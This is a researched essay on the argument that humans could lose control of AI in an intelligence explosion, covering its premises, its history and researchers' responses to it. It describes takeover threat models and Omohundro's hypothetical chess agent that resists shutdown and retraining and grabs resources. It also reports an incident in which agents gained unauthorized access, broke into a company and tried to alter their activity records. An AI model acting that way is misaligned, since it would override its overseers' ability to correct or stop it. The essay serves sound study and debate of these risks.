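# The risk of losing control in an intelligence explosion, and how leading AI researchers have answered it

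## What the argument claims and what counts as answering it

An intelligence explosion is a rapid acceleration of AI progress that would follow if AI systems took over the work of building better AI systems. The statistician I. J. Good named the idea in 1965. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) reports that AI systems now write most of the code at the companies that build them. The leading companies aim to automate the research as well. Some researchers expect people to lose control of AI in such a process. According to the *International AI Safety Report* (2025), some experts consider loss of control implausible, some consider it likely, and others think it has a modest probability but would be serious enough to deserve attention.

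People who worry about this risk often complain that prominent AI researchers have brushed the argument aside without answering it. The complaint also comes from within the field. Stuart Russell, co-author of the field's standard textbook, wrote in *Many Experts Say We Shouldn’t Worry About Superintelligent AI. They’re Wrong* in 2019 that "a great deal of effort has gone into various forms of denial". Anyone can check the complaint against what researchers have written and said, but only with an agreed account of what the argument claims and what a person has to do to answer it.

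### The terms

Chan and colleagues define an intelligence explosion as an AI-driven acceleration that compresses years of AI progress into months or less. This definition concerns only speed, but other writers include more. For *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 researchers and described an intelligence explosion to them as a process that, past a certain point, sustains itself and no longer needs people. In the *Intelligence Explosion FAQ* from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian nonprofit, the process ends with a machine vastly more intelligent than the smartest human. If a laboratory made four years of progress in four months while its staff still chose every research direction, that would be an intelligence explosion by Chan and colleagues' definition but not by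 Field and colleagues' description. The definition by speed is the better one to argue about, because defining the process as one that no longer needs people assumes part of what the argument is supposed to establish.

Most of the current discussion concerns a software-driven intelligence explosion, which would come from better algorithms, data and code while the amount of computing hardware stayed roughly fixed. Developers can use an improved AI system for further research almost at once, while new chips take years of manufacturing and construction.

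Recursive self-improvement means AI systems building better AI systems, which in turn build better ones, with or without human help. This process could be slow if each improvement were harder to find than the last. Here too, usage varies. *When AI builds itself*, a June 2026 essay by Claude developer Anthropic, uses the term for a system that designs its own successor fully autonomously, and adds that "we are not there yet". A month earlier, Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) had applied it to AI that merely contributes to faster AI research, and in that sense it has already begun.

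Loss of control is a state in which people can no longer notice, correct or stop what an AI system does. Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025), at the AI testing organization Apollo Research, compared published definitions and found no agreed one. Much of the disagreement is about permanence. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) uses the term only for cases with no clear path to regaining control, whereas the definition in the European Union's code of practice for AI developers does not imply that the loss is irreversible. A bill before the US Senate includes any system that deviates from its operators' rules, which, read literally, covers ordinary software faults. Stix and colleagues classify events by how many people they harm, how badly, and how hard they are to interrupt. Their three categories are "deviation" (easy to contain), "bounded" loss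 of control (very damaging and very hard to contain, but containable) and "strict" loss of control, with human extinction as their example.

The argument about an intelligence explosion concerns the upper part of that range, but it does not have to conclude that humans would go extinct. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (2026) points out that even a permanent loss of control could leave people alive and marginalized.

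Alignment is the match between what an AI system pursues and what its developers intend. An aligned system is not necessarily good, since one aligned with a developer who means harm will do harm.

### Five premises

To judge whether someone has engaged with an argument, we need to split it into premises that a person can accept or deny separately. In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, Carlsmith (2021) split a related argument, about AI systems that seek power, into six premises. The argument that humans could lose control in an intelligence explosion needs five premises.

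- Capability: AI systems will do AI research as well as the best people do it.
- Use: developers will give them that work, with little human part in it.
- Acceleration: the gains will compound. Each generation of systems will speed up work on the next by enough to outrun whatever slows research down.
- Misdirection: the resulting systems may pursue aims that nobody intended.
- Failed correction: people will not notice this, or will not fix it, in time.

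Capability and use need different evidence. Capability depends largely on research judgment, the ability to judge which problems matter and which results to trust. Anthropic still sees large gaps between its models and skilled people in this area. Use depends on what companies choose and what governments allow. One professor told Field and colleagues that once people become the bottleneck, companies will try to remove them "by all means".

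Acceleration is the most quantitative premise. Chan and colleagues list four frictions that work against it: good ideas get harder to find, experiments need computing power and data, some tasks may be hard to automate, and some processes, such as long training runs, take time. Growth models capture part of the balance between acceleration and these frictions in r, the returns to research effort, which has to stay above 1 for fully automated research to keep speeding itself up. The misdirection premise depends on what training produces, and the failed correction premise depends on monitoring, testing and the willingness to switch a system off.

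### Which premises stand alone

Capability, use and acceleration together produce an intelligence explosion, while misdirection and failed correction together produce a loss of control. Either outcome can occur without the other, and developers' safety rules reflect this. For example, the *International AI Safety Report 2026* includes a table of company frameworks that lists machine learning research and misalignment as separate risks for Google.

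In *Risks From General Artificial Intelligence Without an Intelligence Explosion* (2015), the machine learning researcher Krakovna argued that people could lose control of AI without an explosion. Krakovna thought an explosion fairly likely but would have expected general AI to endanger humanity even if explosions were impossible. An AI system with internet access could copy itself onto thousands of computers at any rate of progress, and institutions that take years to respond may be too slow for a system that reaches human level over months or years. People can also lose control without any resistance from the system. *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (2025) distinguishes active loss of control, in which a system undermines oversight, from passive loss of control, in which people stop exercising it, and notes that either the loss could be instantaneous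 or it could take years.

Conversely, an intelligence explosion could stay under control. Anthropic describes a future in which AI development becomes substantially automated and efficiency gains compound while people still set directions and judge results, and it thinks its evidence points to this future. This is a developer's account of its own prospects, and the scenario depends on human review, which Anthropic says has already become a bottleneck. Still, the scenario is coherent. Anthropic considers two outcomes possible even under full recursive self-improvement. Systems might turn out aligned enough to find safety methods that people have missed, or today's rare misalignments might compound from one generation to the next until people lose control.

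Misdirection and failed correction can also occur separately. Uuk, Koivula and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI*, argue that alignment is sufficient but not necessary for control, because a perfectly aligned system stays controllable and good enough safety measures might contain a misaligned one. They add that researchers dispute whether any measures would be good enough for highly capable systems. Stix and colleagues would dispute that alignment is sufficient, because they expect that malfunctions unrelated to a system's aims could still cause a loss of control after alignment was solved.

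The premises are logically separate, but the truth of some makes others more likely. Chan and colleagues argue that as people take less part in AI research, they have fewer chances to catch problems and lose the expertise to do so. If they are right, the use premise makes failed correction more likely. Acceleration does too, because it leaves less time for repairs. Misdirection adds to the risk through what researchers call instrumental convergence, the claim that agents with very different goals will share intermediate aims, such as staying in operation and gaining resources. If that claim holds, a system with an unintended goal would have a reason to avoid correction.

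If a reader gives each of the five premises an 80 percent chance, assuming the ones before it are true, the conclusion gets about 33 percent. A person can therefore find every step convincing and still doubt the conclusion. Assuming the earlier premises are true can change the result a lot. If the reader thinks correction has a 20 percent chance of failing when AI advances at an ordinary pace and a 60 percent chance in an explosion, then 60 is the figure to multiply, and using 20 makes the result three times too small. The product covers only this one route, and Krakovna's routes add to the total risk.

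A researcher who shows that the gains would fade has therefore fully answered the argument about an intelligence explosion, but has not shown that AI will stay under control.

### Control and security

In everyday usage, people confuse two concerns that have similar names. The control concern is that an AI system acts against its developers. The security concern is that an AI system escapes the developer's protection or is stolen. Stix and colleagues found the same confusion in other fields. In defense, for example, "loss of control" can mean an adversary taking over a weapon or the theft of information.

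If a spy copies a model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained system, that is a security failure but not a control failure, because the model may do exactly what its new owner asks. Control can also fail without any theft, as when a model running on the company's own well-guarded servers quietly biases the training of its successor. People could also release a highly autonomous system on purpose, as the *Singapore Consensus* points out, which fits neither description. Other cases are both kinds of failure. In the July 2026 incident that Chan and colleagues describe, roughly 1,200 OpenAI agents on a cybersecurity test gained unauthorized internet access, broke into the AI company Hugging Face and tried to tamper with the records of what they had done.

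Theft of a model's weights and loss of control over the model need different remedies, which is why company frameworks tend to list security controls separately from safeguards on how a model behaves in use. Protecting the weights from theft does nothing about a misdirected system running inside the laboratory. A researcher who responds to the concern about control by praising a laboratory's cybersecurity has therefore not answered it.

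### Three grades of response

A *statement* is a claim that the argument is right or wrong, made without naming a premise and giving grounds. In a *reasoned answer*, a person names the premise they accept or deny and gives a reason or evidence. They can use any label for the premise, as long as a fair reader can tell which step is at issue. An *exchange* is a reasoned answer that also responds to the other side's reply.

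The following invented examples of a statement, a reasoned answer and an exchange all concern acceleration. A professor makes a statement by telling an audience that runaway self-improvement is a fantasy. A colleague gives a reasoned answer by saying that the gains will fade because each advance in training methods takes more experiments than the one before, and experiments need chips, which automated researchers cannot produce by thought alone. Someone then objects that better methods let researchers predict large training runs from small ones, so each advance should need fewer chips. The two have an exchange when the colleague replies that small runs have been poor guides to the changes that mattered most, and says which measurement would settle the question. This example is close to a current dispute. Chan and colleagues set out both sides of the question about small experiments and conclude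 that nobody has the data to decide it.

The test must apply to both sides. "AI will soon improve itself beyond our control" is a statement in the same sense as "AI will do no such thing", and neither becomes stronger because a famous person signs it. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who believes in the danger, wrote in MIRI's *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* (2017) that "an invalid argument for a true conclusion is still a bad argument". That reply counts as part of an exchange because it addresses the points made by Chollet, a machine learning researcher who had denied that an explosion was possible.

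The grades describe only the form of an answer, so a reasoned answer can still be a bad one. One remark that Russell thought hardly worth refuting is that calculators are superhuman at arithmetic and have not taken over the world, so superhuman AI is nothing to worry about. Read generously, this is an objection to misdirection with a reason attached. The reason is poor, since a calculator pursues no aims that could go wrong. But we can explain why it is poor, which we can't do when a skeptic gives no reason. Russell complains both that skeptics give no arguments and that they give feeble ones, and these charges should be judged separately.

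Grounds also don't have to be conclusive. Uuk and colleagues reviewed 19 empirical studies of properties such as deception and self-preservation in systems available up to mid-2025. They judged loss of control "weakly plausible", a label that describes the quality and direction of the evidence, not a probability. A worried researcher who cites the experiments on deception gives grounds, and so does a skeptic who replies that none of the 19 studies carries over well to real-world use. *Against the singularity hypothesis* (Thorstad, 2024) gives a skeptic's reasoned answer to the acceleration premise, arguing that the case for rapid self-improvement rests on growth assumptions without enough support.

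Researchers' short remarks to journalists may leave out their arguments. In May 2026, Axios reported that Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, saw a better than 60 percent chance that an AI model would fully train its successor by the end of 2028. Axios quoted one sentence about the trend as his reason. A month later, Clark and Marina Favaro published *When AI builds itself*, which included measurements of how long a task AI systems can complete, counts of the code they write, and a passage on why Clark and Favaro might be wrong. A critic who had read only the Axios article would have thought Clark had no argument for his forecast. Skeptics whom reporters quote in a single line deserve the same care. A critic would need to check a researcher's papers, lectures and long essays before concluding that the researcher has no argument.

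### Who counts as a mainstream AI figure

The complaint is about mainstream AI figures, meaning prominent researchers whose standing comes from technical work in AI, as shown by a major prize, office in a professional society or scientific leadership of a leading laboratory. Chan's co-authors Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and Andrew Barto clearly qualify because they have won the Turing Award, computing's highest prize. So does Jakub Pachocki, another co-author, who is OpenAI's chief scientist. Co-author Hilary Greaves, of Oxford, and Thorstad do not qualify because they are philosophers.

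One could object that this boundary selects for the wrong skill. According to the World Economic Forum's *Two mistakes about the threat from artificial intelligence* (2014), AI scientists are experts at building systems, not at long-term forecasting, where their record is mixed at best. This objection is strongest on acceleration, which is partly a question about the economics of research. It is weaker on misdirection, where the relevant expertise is knowing how training works.

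The choice of whom to count as mainstream can also skew the result. Field and colleagues found academics more skeptical of explosive growth than researchers at the leading companies. Only 25 of the 182 people they invited took part, so this is weak evidence, but it suggests that a mainstream made up of laboratory chiefs would look more convinced than one made up of professors. Laboratory chiefs see results that outsiders do not, but they also have money and reputation at stake.

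None of this affects whose arguments deserve consideration. Thorstad's case against the growth assumptions would be no stronger or weaker if he had won a Turing Award. But it can't substitute for an answer that a mainstream researcher never gave.

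## How the argument was built, 1951 to 2008

Alan Turing stated the argument's conclusion before anyone had worked out its steps. *Intelligent Machinery, A Heretical Theory* (Turing, 1951), a talk for a BBC radio discussion programme in Manchester, described how machines might learn. Turing thought that once machine thinking had started, it would soon "outstrip our feeble powers". The machines would not die, and they could sharpen their wits by talking to one another. He concluded that at some stage people should "expect the machines to take control". *AI Risk & Opportunity* (Muehlhauser, 2012), a timeline of early ideas about AI risk, lists the talk as an argument for a rapid move from machine intelligence to machine takeover.

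Turing's machines improve by learning, though, and he did not describe them designing their successors. He also did not explain why machines that could take control would do so. *Is There Danger Ahead With AI?* (Wilks, 2019) quotes another talk from that year, in which Turing mentioned the remedy most people still think of first, "turning off the power at strategic moments". He seems to have thought it might work, because he said that even then people would feel "greatly humbled" as a species.

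### Good's inference

I. J. Good, who had worked with Turing on wartime codebreaking, added the mechanism to the argument in *Speculations on perceptrons and other automata* (1959), a report for IBM. He wrote that people could have a good enough machine design a better one, and that an "explosion" would clearly follow. It might end in a utopia or in the extermination of the human race, depending on how the machines handled the problem. He thought the important thing was to give them "the aim of serving human beings". Good thus described both acceleration and misdirection in one paragraph, six years before his widely quoted 1965 paper.

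Good (1962), in *The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence*, described the steps that could lead to an intelligence explosion. He thought the main difficulty would be building a machine with the latent intelligence of a small lizard. From there, engineers could probably reach the level of a human baby at many times the expense, and that of the baby Newton for a small percentage more. They would educate this machine, teach it how it was built and ask it to design a larger and far more economical one. Good used "explosive" to mean "far faster than has ever occurred before in any science", which is close to the speed-based definition that Chan and colleagues use today.

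Good also wrote in the 1962 essay that machine intelligence might have a ceiling, because a brain above a certain size might be impossible to organize, just as businesses and countries can be too large. He thought a ceiling was unlikely, but gave little reason for this beyond suggesting other explanations for why human brains are no bigger, such as the risk of becoming top-heavy. One of the volume's editors added that some problems, such as those in psychical research, might be so hard that even a very good artificial intelligence would take a very long time over them. The objection has held up better than the example, and is an early form of the argument that good ideas get harder to find.

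The famous version is only a few sentences long. Good (1965), in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, reasoned as follows:

1. By definition, an ultraintelligent machine far outdoes any person, however clever, at every intellectual activity.
2. Designing machines is an intellectual activity.
3. So an ultraintelligent machine could design better machines than people can.
4. There would then "unquestionably" be an intelligence explosion, and human intelligence would be left far behind.
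5. So people need never invent anything after the first ultraintelligent machine, as long as it is "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control".

The first three steps are nearly sound. Their one flaw is that the definition compares the machine with any single person, while thousands of people design computers together. A machine could be better than any single engineer and still be slower than all of them working together.

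The fourth step has a larger gap. Suppose that the first machine designs a successor 10 percent better than itself, that successor designs one 5 percent better, the next improvement is 2.5 percent, and so on. Every machine designs a better one, but the total gain never reaches 22 percent. Good's argument therefore needed a further premise about how much each gain in intelligence adds to the ability to make the next one. *The Singularity*, the philosopher Chalmers's 2010 analysis of the argument, made such a premise explicit by stating that increases in intelligence have to bring proportionate increases in the capacity to design intelligent systems. Good neither stated this premise nor gave a reason for it, and wrote only that the explosion would "unquestionably" follow.

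Good argued hardest for the capability premise. Most of the 1965 paper is about how to build the machine, which Good expected to contain a very large artificial neural network, to learn partly by reinforcement and to be good at language. His guess about the design was remarkable, but he was wrong about the date, since he thought it more likely than not that someone would build the machine before 2000. He also answered B. V. Bowden, who had said on British television in 1962 that there was no point in building a machine as intelligent as a man, since people can make human brains more easily "by the usual method". Good agreed that such a machine would be uneconomical, but replied that if anyone could build it, they could probably build an ultraintelligent one at double the cost.

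Good offered an economic motive for the use premise. Someone had estimated that the economist John Maynard Keynes was worth at least £100 billion to the world, and Good suggested valuing an ultraintelligent machine at a million times that, a "megakeynes", "although the sign is uncertain". He also answered a story in which a machine refuses to design a better one because it doesn't want to lose its job, replying that such a machine could gradually improve itself instead. He raised misdirection only as a possibility, when he called the sign uncertain and remarked that the human race might become redundant. Failed correction is implicit in his proviso about docility.

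That proviso is nearly circular, because it relies on the machine to supply the method for controlling it. An uncooperative machine would have no reason to give a method that works, so people would need its cooperation before they could learn how to control it. The proviso could still work if a machine cooperated while it was limited and taught people how to keep its more capable successors in check. Anthropic similarly hopes that aligned systems will find safety methods that people have missed. But this approach depends on the first machine being docile, and Good did not say how to achieve that.

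In the first sentence of the 1965 paper, Good wrote that human survival depends on building an ultraintelligent machine early, so that paper was not a warning either. He later changed his mind. According to the writer James Barrat's *Our Final Invention* (2013), Good suggested in autobiographical notes from 1998 that "survival" should be replaced by "extinction", because international competition would keep people from stopping the machines. This argument supports the use premise and was missing from the 1965 paper.

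### Wiener's warning and Samuel's refutation

By 1965, Norbert Wiener had already argued for the two premises that Good left open. Wiener was a mathematician at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology who had founded cybernetics, the study of communication and control in animals and machines. In *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*, published in *Science*, Wiener (1960) argued that people may fail to correct a machine because they are slower than it is. They may eventually be able to understand any machine they build, but that does not help if they understand what it did long after it has finished.

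Wiener saw that correcting a machine takes information as well as power. He compared people in charge of a fast machine to a patient with ataxia, whose muscles work but who cannot stand because they no longer sense their body's position. He warned that "we may not know, until too late, when to turn it off", so it is not enough to rely on the power switch, as Turing's listeners might have.

His examples of misdirection are machines that do exactly what people told them to do. If someone programs a bottle factory for maximum productivity, it may bankrupt its owner with unsalable bottles before he learns that he should have stopped production six months earlier. If engineers use a war game to train a machine for war, and the game's scoring does not match what the country wants, the machine may win on points "at the cost of every interest we have at heart". Either machine can do this harm without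 malice or a will, if its purpose differs from the one people had in mind and it acts too fast for anyone to step in.

Wiener's best evidence that machines could surprise their makers was a checkers program by Arthur Samuel, a machine learning pioneer at IBM. Programs of this kind score each possible move by a weighted sum of features such as the number of pieces, their mobility and their command of the board. Between games, they review the record and look for weights that fit the won games better than the lost ones. Weights of 9, 4 and 4 might become 10, 3 and 2 without anyone choosing the new values. After 10 to 20 hours of play, Samuel's program was markedly better at checkers than he was.

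Samuel published a refutation in *Science* four months later. "A machine is not a genie, it does not work by magic," he wrote, in a passage reprinted in Today in Science History's *Arthur L. Samuel Quotes*. Pessimists Archive's *The Original AI Doomer* quotes the passage more fully, including his denial that a machine has a will and his claim that, "Wiener to the contrary, nothing comes out which has not been put in". His reason was that a machine's apparent intentions are the programmer's own, or "subsidiary intentions derived from these" by rules the programmer specified. He argued that anyone who believed otherwise must believe in magic or believe that the human will is an illusion.

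This is a direct, reasoned answer to the misdirection premise. Wiener had opened his article by rejecting the idea that nothing can come out of a machine that people have not put in, and Samuel contradicted him on that point by name. But Samuel's reason doesn't apply to Wiener's main cases. The bottle factory bankrupts its owner even though it has no will and nothing comes out of it that people did not put in.

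In *God and Golem, Inc* (1964), Wiener returned to the objection that the designer builds all of a machine's unexpected intelligence into it. He wrote that this was true in one sense, but that the designer need not have foreseen the machine's new habits. If Samuel had foreseen all of his checkers program's habits, he should have had no trouble beating it, but it beat him rather consistently for a considerable period. Wiener acknowledged that this evidence was limited, because Samuel was no checkers expert to begin with and started winning again after some instruction and practice.

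Wiener and Samuel each answered a point the other had made, but their exchange was narrow. They argued about whether machines can be original, and Wiener won that argument because Samuel's own program was the counterexample. Samuel's argument about the will did not settle whether an obedient machine can ruin its owner.

Samuel argued less in his later remarks. The abstract of Samuel (1962), in *Artificial Intelligence*, begins by calling AI "neither a myth nor a threat to man", which by itself gives no reason. In drafts of a commentary on one of Wiener's older papers, Samuel (1981) wrote that Wiener had developed an "almost paranoid obsession" with the dangers of automation. He thought events had shown the fears to be largely unjustified, since computers had done so much good. That is a reason, but it applies only to the computers of 1981. Samuel disagreed with Wiener much more about the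 danger of computers than about what they could do. In the same drafts, he expected new chips to take computers into many areas that Wiener had thought closed to them, and supposed that this would have made Wiener's obsession worse.

### Where Solomonoff's infinity comes from

In 1985, Ray Solomonoff tried to calculate how fast AI could speed up its own development, which neither Good nor Wiener had attempted. Solomonoff was a central figure in the field. The obituary *Raymond J. Solomonoff 1926-2009* lists him among the ten or so people who attended the 1956 Dartmouth conference, which gave AI its name.

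In *The time scale of artificial intelligence*, Solomonoff (1985) distinguished three machines: one with roughly the problem-solving ability of one person, one equal to the whole community of computer scientists, and one many times more capable than that community. These stages fill a gap in Good's definition between outdoing any one engineer and outdoing all of them. People would reach the second stage by building about ten thousand copies of the first machine.

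The model has two changing quantities. The size of the computer science community, human and artificial together, is c, and the amount of computing power that a dollar buys is x. Both start at 1. The rate of spending on AI computers, R, is fixed. Two equations connect them:

dc/dt = R · x

d(ln x)/dt = A · c

In the first equation, a given sum of money buys more artificial researchers as computing gets cheaper. In the second, the percentage rate at which computing gets cheaper is proportional to c, the size of the research community, with A as the constant of proportionality. Solomonoff set A to 0.1733 so that the human community alone, with c equal to 1, would double computing power per dollar every four years, his estimate of the trend at the time. Once there are as many artificial researchers as human ones, c is 2 and the doubling takes two years.

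Combining the equations gives:

dc/dt = A(c² − 1)/2 + R

The infinity comes from the c², because when growth is proportional to the square of the community's size, each doubling takes about half as long as the one before. If the first took four years, the next would take two, then one, and so on, and infinitely many doublings would fit into eight years. If growth were proportional to the size itself, every doubling would take equally long and the community would never become infinite. Solomonoff calculated that c becomes infinite after 4.6 years if R is 1, after 11 years if R is 0.1 and after 21.5 years if R is 0.01. A budget a hundred times smaller therefore makes the wait less than five times as long.

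Solomonoff did not believe in the infinity. He noted that when one turns up in science, it usually means the equations stop being valid near that point. He claimed only that the community would probably grow at least a hundredfold in the 11 years. He identified the assumption that computing would keep getting cheaper as a weak point. Past progress had depended on a series of radically new technologies, from vacuum tubes to integrated circuits, and for those not yet discovered "we only have a faith based on performance of the past".

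A related assumption in the second equation is that a given number of researchers always achieves the same percentage gain per year, no matter how much their predecessors have already found. If each doubling of computing power per dollar instead halved the percentage gain that the same researchers could make, the two equations would produce ordinary exponential growth, with no infinity. So the model shows what follows if research does not get harder, or does not get harder too quickly, but it does not establish the acceleration premise. Later work, including Yudkowsky's 2013 paper on returns to cognitive investment and the philosopher Toby Ord's 2026 analysis of growth curves, is about what should replace that assumption.

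Solomonoff worried about people more than machines. He asked his readers to imagine relativity, cars, airplanes, nuclear weapons, lasers and computers all arriving in a single year. Society had handled nuclear energy badly even with decades to think about it. He hoped the machines would explain new technologies and predict their effects, and he thought people would be foolish to use any technology they could not understand. He didn't consider whether the machines might have aims of their own.

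### Why a harmless goal might not stay harmless

In *The Coming Technological Singularity*, the mathematician and novelist Vernor Vinge (1993) expected superhuman intelligence between 2005 and 2030. He complained that Good had not followed the intelligence explosion to its "most disturbing consequences", and said that a superhuman machine would be no more humankind's tool than humans are the tools of rabbits. But rabbits did not design humans, and the comparison gives no reason to think that a machine built to serve people would stop serving them.

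In *The Basic AI Drives* (2008), Steve Omohundro, a computer scientist with a background in machine learning, argued that sufficiently advanced AI systems would tend to stay in operation, gain resources, protect their goals from change and improve themselves, unless their designers deliberately counteracted these tendencies. Later writers call this idea instrumental convergence. Omohundro used a chess-playing robot as his example.

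Suppose an agent's only goal is to win as many games of chess as it can over the next year. It plays 100 games a day and wins 90. It can expect 32,850 wins if it keeps running and none if its operator switches it off tonight. Survival is not part of its goal, but an agent that compares these two futures will prefer to stay on. It would give up a day of chess, and so 90 wins, to prevent the shutdown.

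Now suppose that extra computing power would raise the agent's wins to 95 a day. That is 1,825 more wins a year, so the agent has a reason to get the power, regardless of who was using it before. Or suppose that the operator wants to retrain it to play Go. A Go player wins no games of chess, so the agent, judging by its current goal, has a reason to avoid retraining. It would resist correction even if it disliked no one. The Singularity Institute, as MIRI was then called, drew the same conclusion in a paper about AI risk. It argued that the danger lay in a machine's use of scarce resources that people need to survive, not in malice.

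Samuel had granted in his refutation that a machine could have subsidiary intentions, derived by rules from the programmer's intentions. Although he did not intend the point this way, Omohundro's drives are subsidiary intentions, because they follow from the goal the programmer sets, such as playing chess.

How widely the argument applies depends on the kind of system, and the main objection is that real systems may not work like the chess agent. The chess agent has a single fixed goal, adds up its results over a long future and compares every option by the total. A program that answers one question and stops has no future total to protect. A system with many conflicting habits may prefer staying switched on in one situation and be indifferent in another, with no overall ranking behind those preferences. If real systems are like this, Omohundro has described the behavior of an idealized agent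 that nobody has to build.

Omohundro replied that an agent with inconsistent preferences wastes resources. A person who prefers the second of three cities to the first, the third to the second, and the first to the third will pay for taxi rides in a circle forever and never be satisfied. An agent that can examine and change itself would notice this waste and repair its preferences. The economic theory of rational choice, which Omohundro drew on, shows that an agent whose preferences meet certain consistency conditions acts as if it were maximizing the expected value of a single score.

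This reply only partly supports Omohundro's argument. It applies to agents that already care about wasting resources and can rewrite themselves, so it assumes some of the goal-seeking it is meant to explain. Consistency alone also doesn't produce the drives. The AI safety researcher Rohin Shah pointed out in 2018 that any behavior can be described as maximizing some score, even that of a robot that only twitches, and such a robot has no use for more computers. The drives come from having a goal about the state of the world over a long period and being able to plan for it. The argument is strong for agents like that, and the chess example shows how little else is needed. Whether developers will train such agents depends on training and on what customers want, so Omohundro's reasoning cannot settle it.

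### One project or the whole economy

In late 2008 Yudkowsky and the economist Robin Hanson spent several weeks arguing about the acceleration premise on *Overcoming Bias*, a blog they both wrote for. MIRI later collected their posts in a book, *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013). "Foom" was Yudkowsky's word for a sudden, local takeoff, in which one project's AI would go from unremarkable to far more capable than anything else in the world in weeks or hours rather than years or decades.

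Yudkowsky's best argument was about an AI that improves itself. People have improved their tools, institutions and knowledge over the centuries, but with much the same brains, which has kept progress fairly steady. An AI that rewrites its own design doesn't have that limit, and each gain helps it make the next. Yudkowsky thought that such a process would either stall or accelerate rapidly. For it to continue at a pace that people could comfortably follow, further improvements would have to get harder at almost exactly the right rate, and nobody had a reason to expect that. He also pointed to human evolution. Fairly modest changes to the brain of an ape had produced a species that went to the moon, so a small change in design can apparently make a very large difference to what a mind can do.

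Hanson had studied the long-run history of the economy and thought that its growth had sped up enormously with the arrival of farming and again with industry. Another such jump, perhaps from AI or from computer emulations of human brains, might make the world economy double in months or less, compared with about 15 years today. But he denied that one project would do this alone. No single farming village or factory town had ever outgrown the rest of the world put together. Useful innovations leak, get copied and get sold, and most are worth much more when combined with other people's.

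Hanson's strongest argument was that a capable mind owes most of its power to a very large stock of specific knowledge and methods, and only a little to a few deep insights about design. If so, a small team would have to reproduce or surpass what millions of people have built up. It would do better to buy most of what it needs from others, as firms do, but then the others would grow too. A local takeoff would require one team to make a design advance much bigger than any in the history of computing and keep it to itself.

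The main question between Yudkowsky and Hanson is therefore how much of intelligence comes from general design and how much from accumulated content. Later AI systems fit each view only in part. They use a small number of general learning methods, as Yudkowsky would have expected, but they learn from an enormous amount of human writing on hardware that only rich organizations can afford, which is closer to Hanson's view.

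The answer matters most for the failed correction premise. In Yudkowsky's scenario, a single team has to get its system's aims right the first time, because no rival or government is strong enough to intervene afterward. In Hanson's, many owners run many systems, and other people can notice one that misbehaves and act against it. His scenario still isn't safe, because an economy that doubles every month gives everyone very little time to react, and all the owners could make the same mistake.

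Hanson and Yudkowsky answered each other better than the two sides did in any other exchange of the period. They identified the step they disagreed on, gave reasons, kept replying, and resumed the argument in a live debate in 2011. But no mainstream AI figure took part. Hanson, the skeptic, had done AI research at Lockheed and NASA before turning to economics, so he had more experience building AI than Yudkowsky, who was self-taught and worked for a nonprofit. The book's guest contributors were James Miller, also an economist, and Carl Shulman, who studied the risks of AI but did not build it.

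Wiener and Samuel had argued in *Science*, where anyone in the field could have joined in. By 2008 the discussion had moved to a blog, and Solomonoff had published his equations in a management journal. Most AI researchers had probably never seen the full argument, so their silence until then is poor evidence that they had no answer to it.

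## The first answers from AI researchers, 2009 to 2013

In 2008 Eric Horvitz, a Microsoft researcher who was then president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), set up a panel of leading AI researchers to study the long-term future of AI. AAAI asked the panel to review and respond to concerns about the loss of human control, and cited Good's intelligence explosion and Vinge's singularity as examples.

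### The panel and its missing rationale

Horvitz chaired the panel with Bart Selman of Cornell University. Its 25 members were mainstream AI researchers, including Tom Mitchell, who wrote a standard textbook on machine learning, and Sebastian Thrun, who had led the team that built a prize-winning self-driving car. The members split into three groups and talked by email and phone for several months. In February 2009, 19 of them met for two days at Asilomar in California, where biologists had met in 1975 to discuss the risks of recombinant DNA.

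In August 2009, Horvitz and Selman summarized the panel's results in an interim report, *AAAI Presidential Panel on Long-Term AI Futures*. The panelists were skeptical overall about an intelligence explosion and large-scale loss of control. They still saw value in more research on how to understand and verify the behavior of complex systems, and some wanted researchers to define "intelligence explosion" better. The group that discussed these questions proposed telling the public about "the low likelihood of the radical outcomes" and "sharing the rationale for the overall comfort of scientists in this realm".

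The interim report does not contain that rationale. Horvitz and Selman reported skepticism among the panelists but didn't say which step of the argument the panelists doubted. They came closest to a reason when they explained why AI in 2009 was unlike genetics in 1975. Biologists had faced urgent, fast-moving developments, whereas AI scientists called their own progress "somewhat disappointing in its pace". Slow progress is a reason to doubt that AI will soon do research as well as people, but it doesn't suggest that the gains would fade once AI could do so, or that people would keep control of the result.

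The panel's confidence is also hard to reconcile with its request for a definition. If some panelists thought the idea needed more work before anyone could assess it, it is unclear what the others had judged unlikely. Horvitz and Selman mostly attributed the concern to the public, futurists and science-fiction writers. They mentioned Ray Kurzweil and Isaac Asimov but not Good, Wiener or Omohundro, so their readers would not have learned that scientists had made the case too.

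Horvitz and Selman wrote that the panel had yet to issue its final report. In 2026 AAAI's page on the panel still offered only the chairs' report, slides from a 2009 conference briefing and a newspaper article. AAAI's *Asilomar Meeting on Long-Term AI Futures*, a page on Horvitz's website, lists no final report either. The panel apparently never published that report or any other full account of why scientists were comfortable.

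Someone later asked David McAllester, who had chaired the group on pace and control, whether there had been any progress in sharing the rationale. McAllester replied that many people had supported the report's wording, but that he himself would not dismiss the idea of "an AI chain reaction" within a few decades. He added, "I am trying my very hardest to make it happen." His reply, too, was a statement without reasons, but it shows that the person who led the discussion of the question did not share the interim report's view. Horvitz also told an interviewer that views had been mixed and that he had mixed feelings himself.

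In his slides *Intelligence Explosion*, from about five years after the panel, Selman wrote that the panelists had seen no great urgency and had found the warnings, which came from outside AI, alarmist. A good fraction of AI researchers had since changed their minds, he said, mainly because machine perception had started to work after more than 50 years. Researchers had developed their planning and reasoning methods on the assumption that the system would be given a description of its surroundings, but nothing could provide one. Once systems began to see and hear, all of those methods became more useful at once. Selman also noted that the field had not predicted the success of neural networks, which came from mid-1980s ideas combined with several orders of magnitude more computing power and data.

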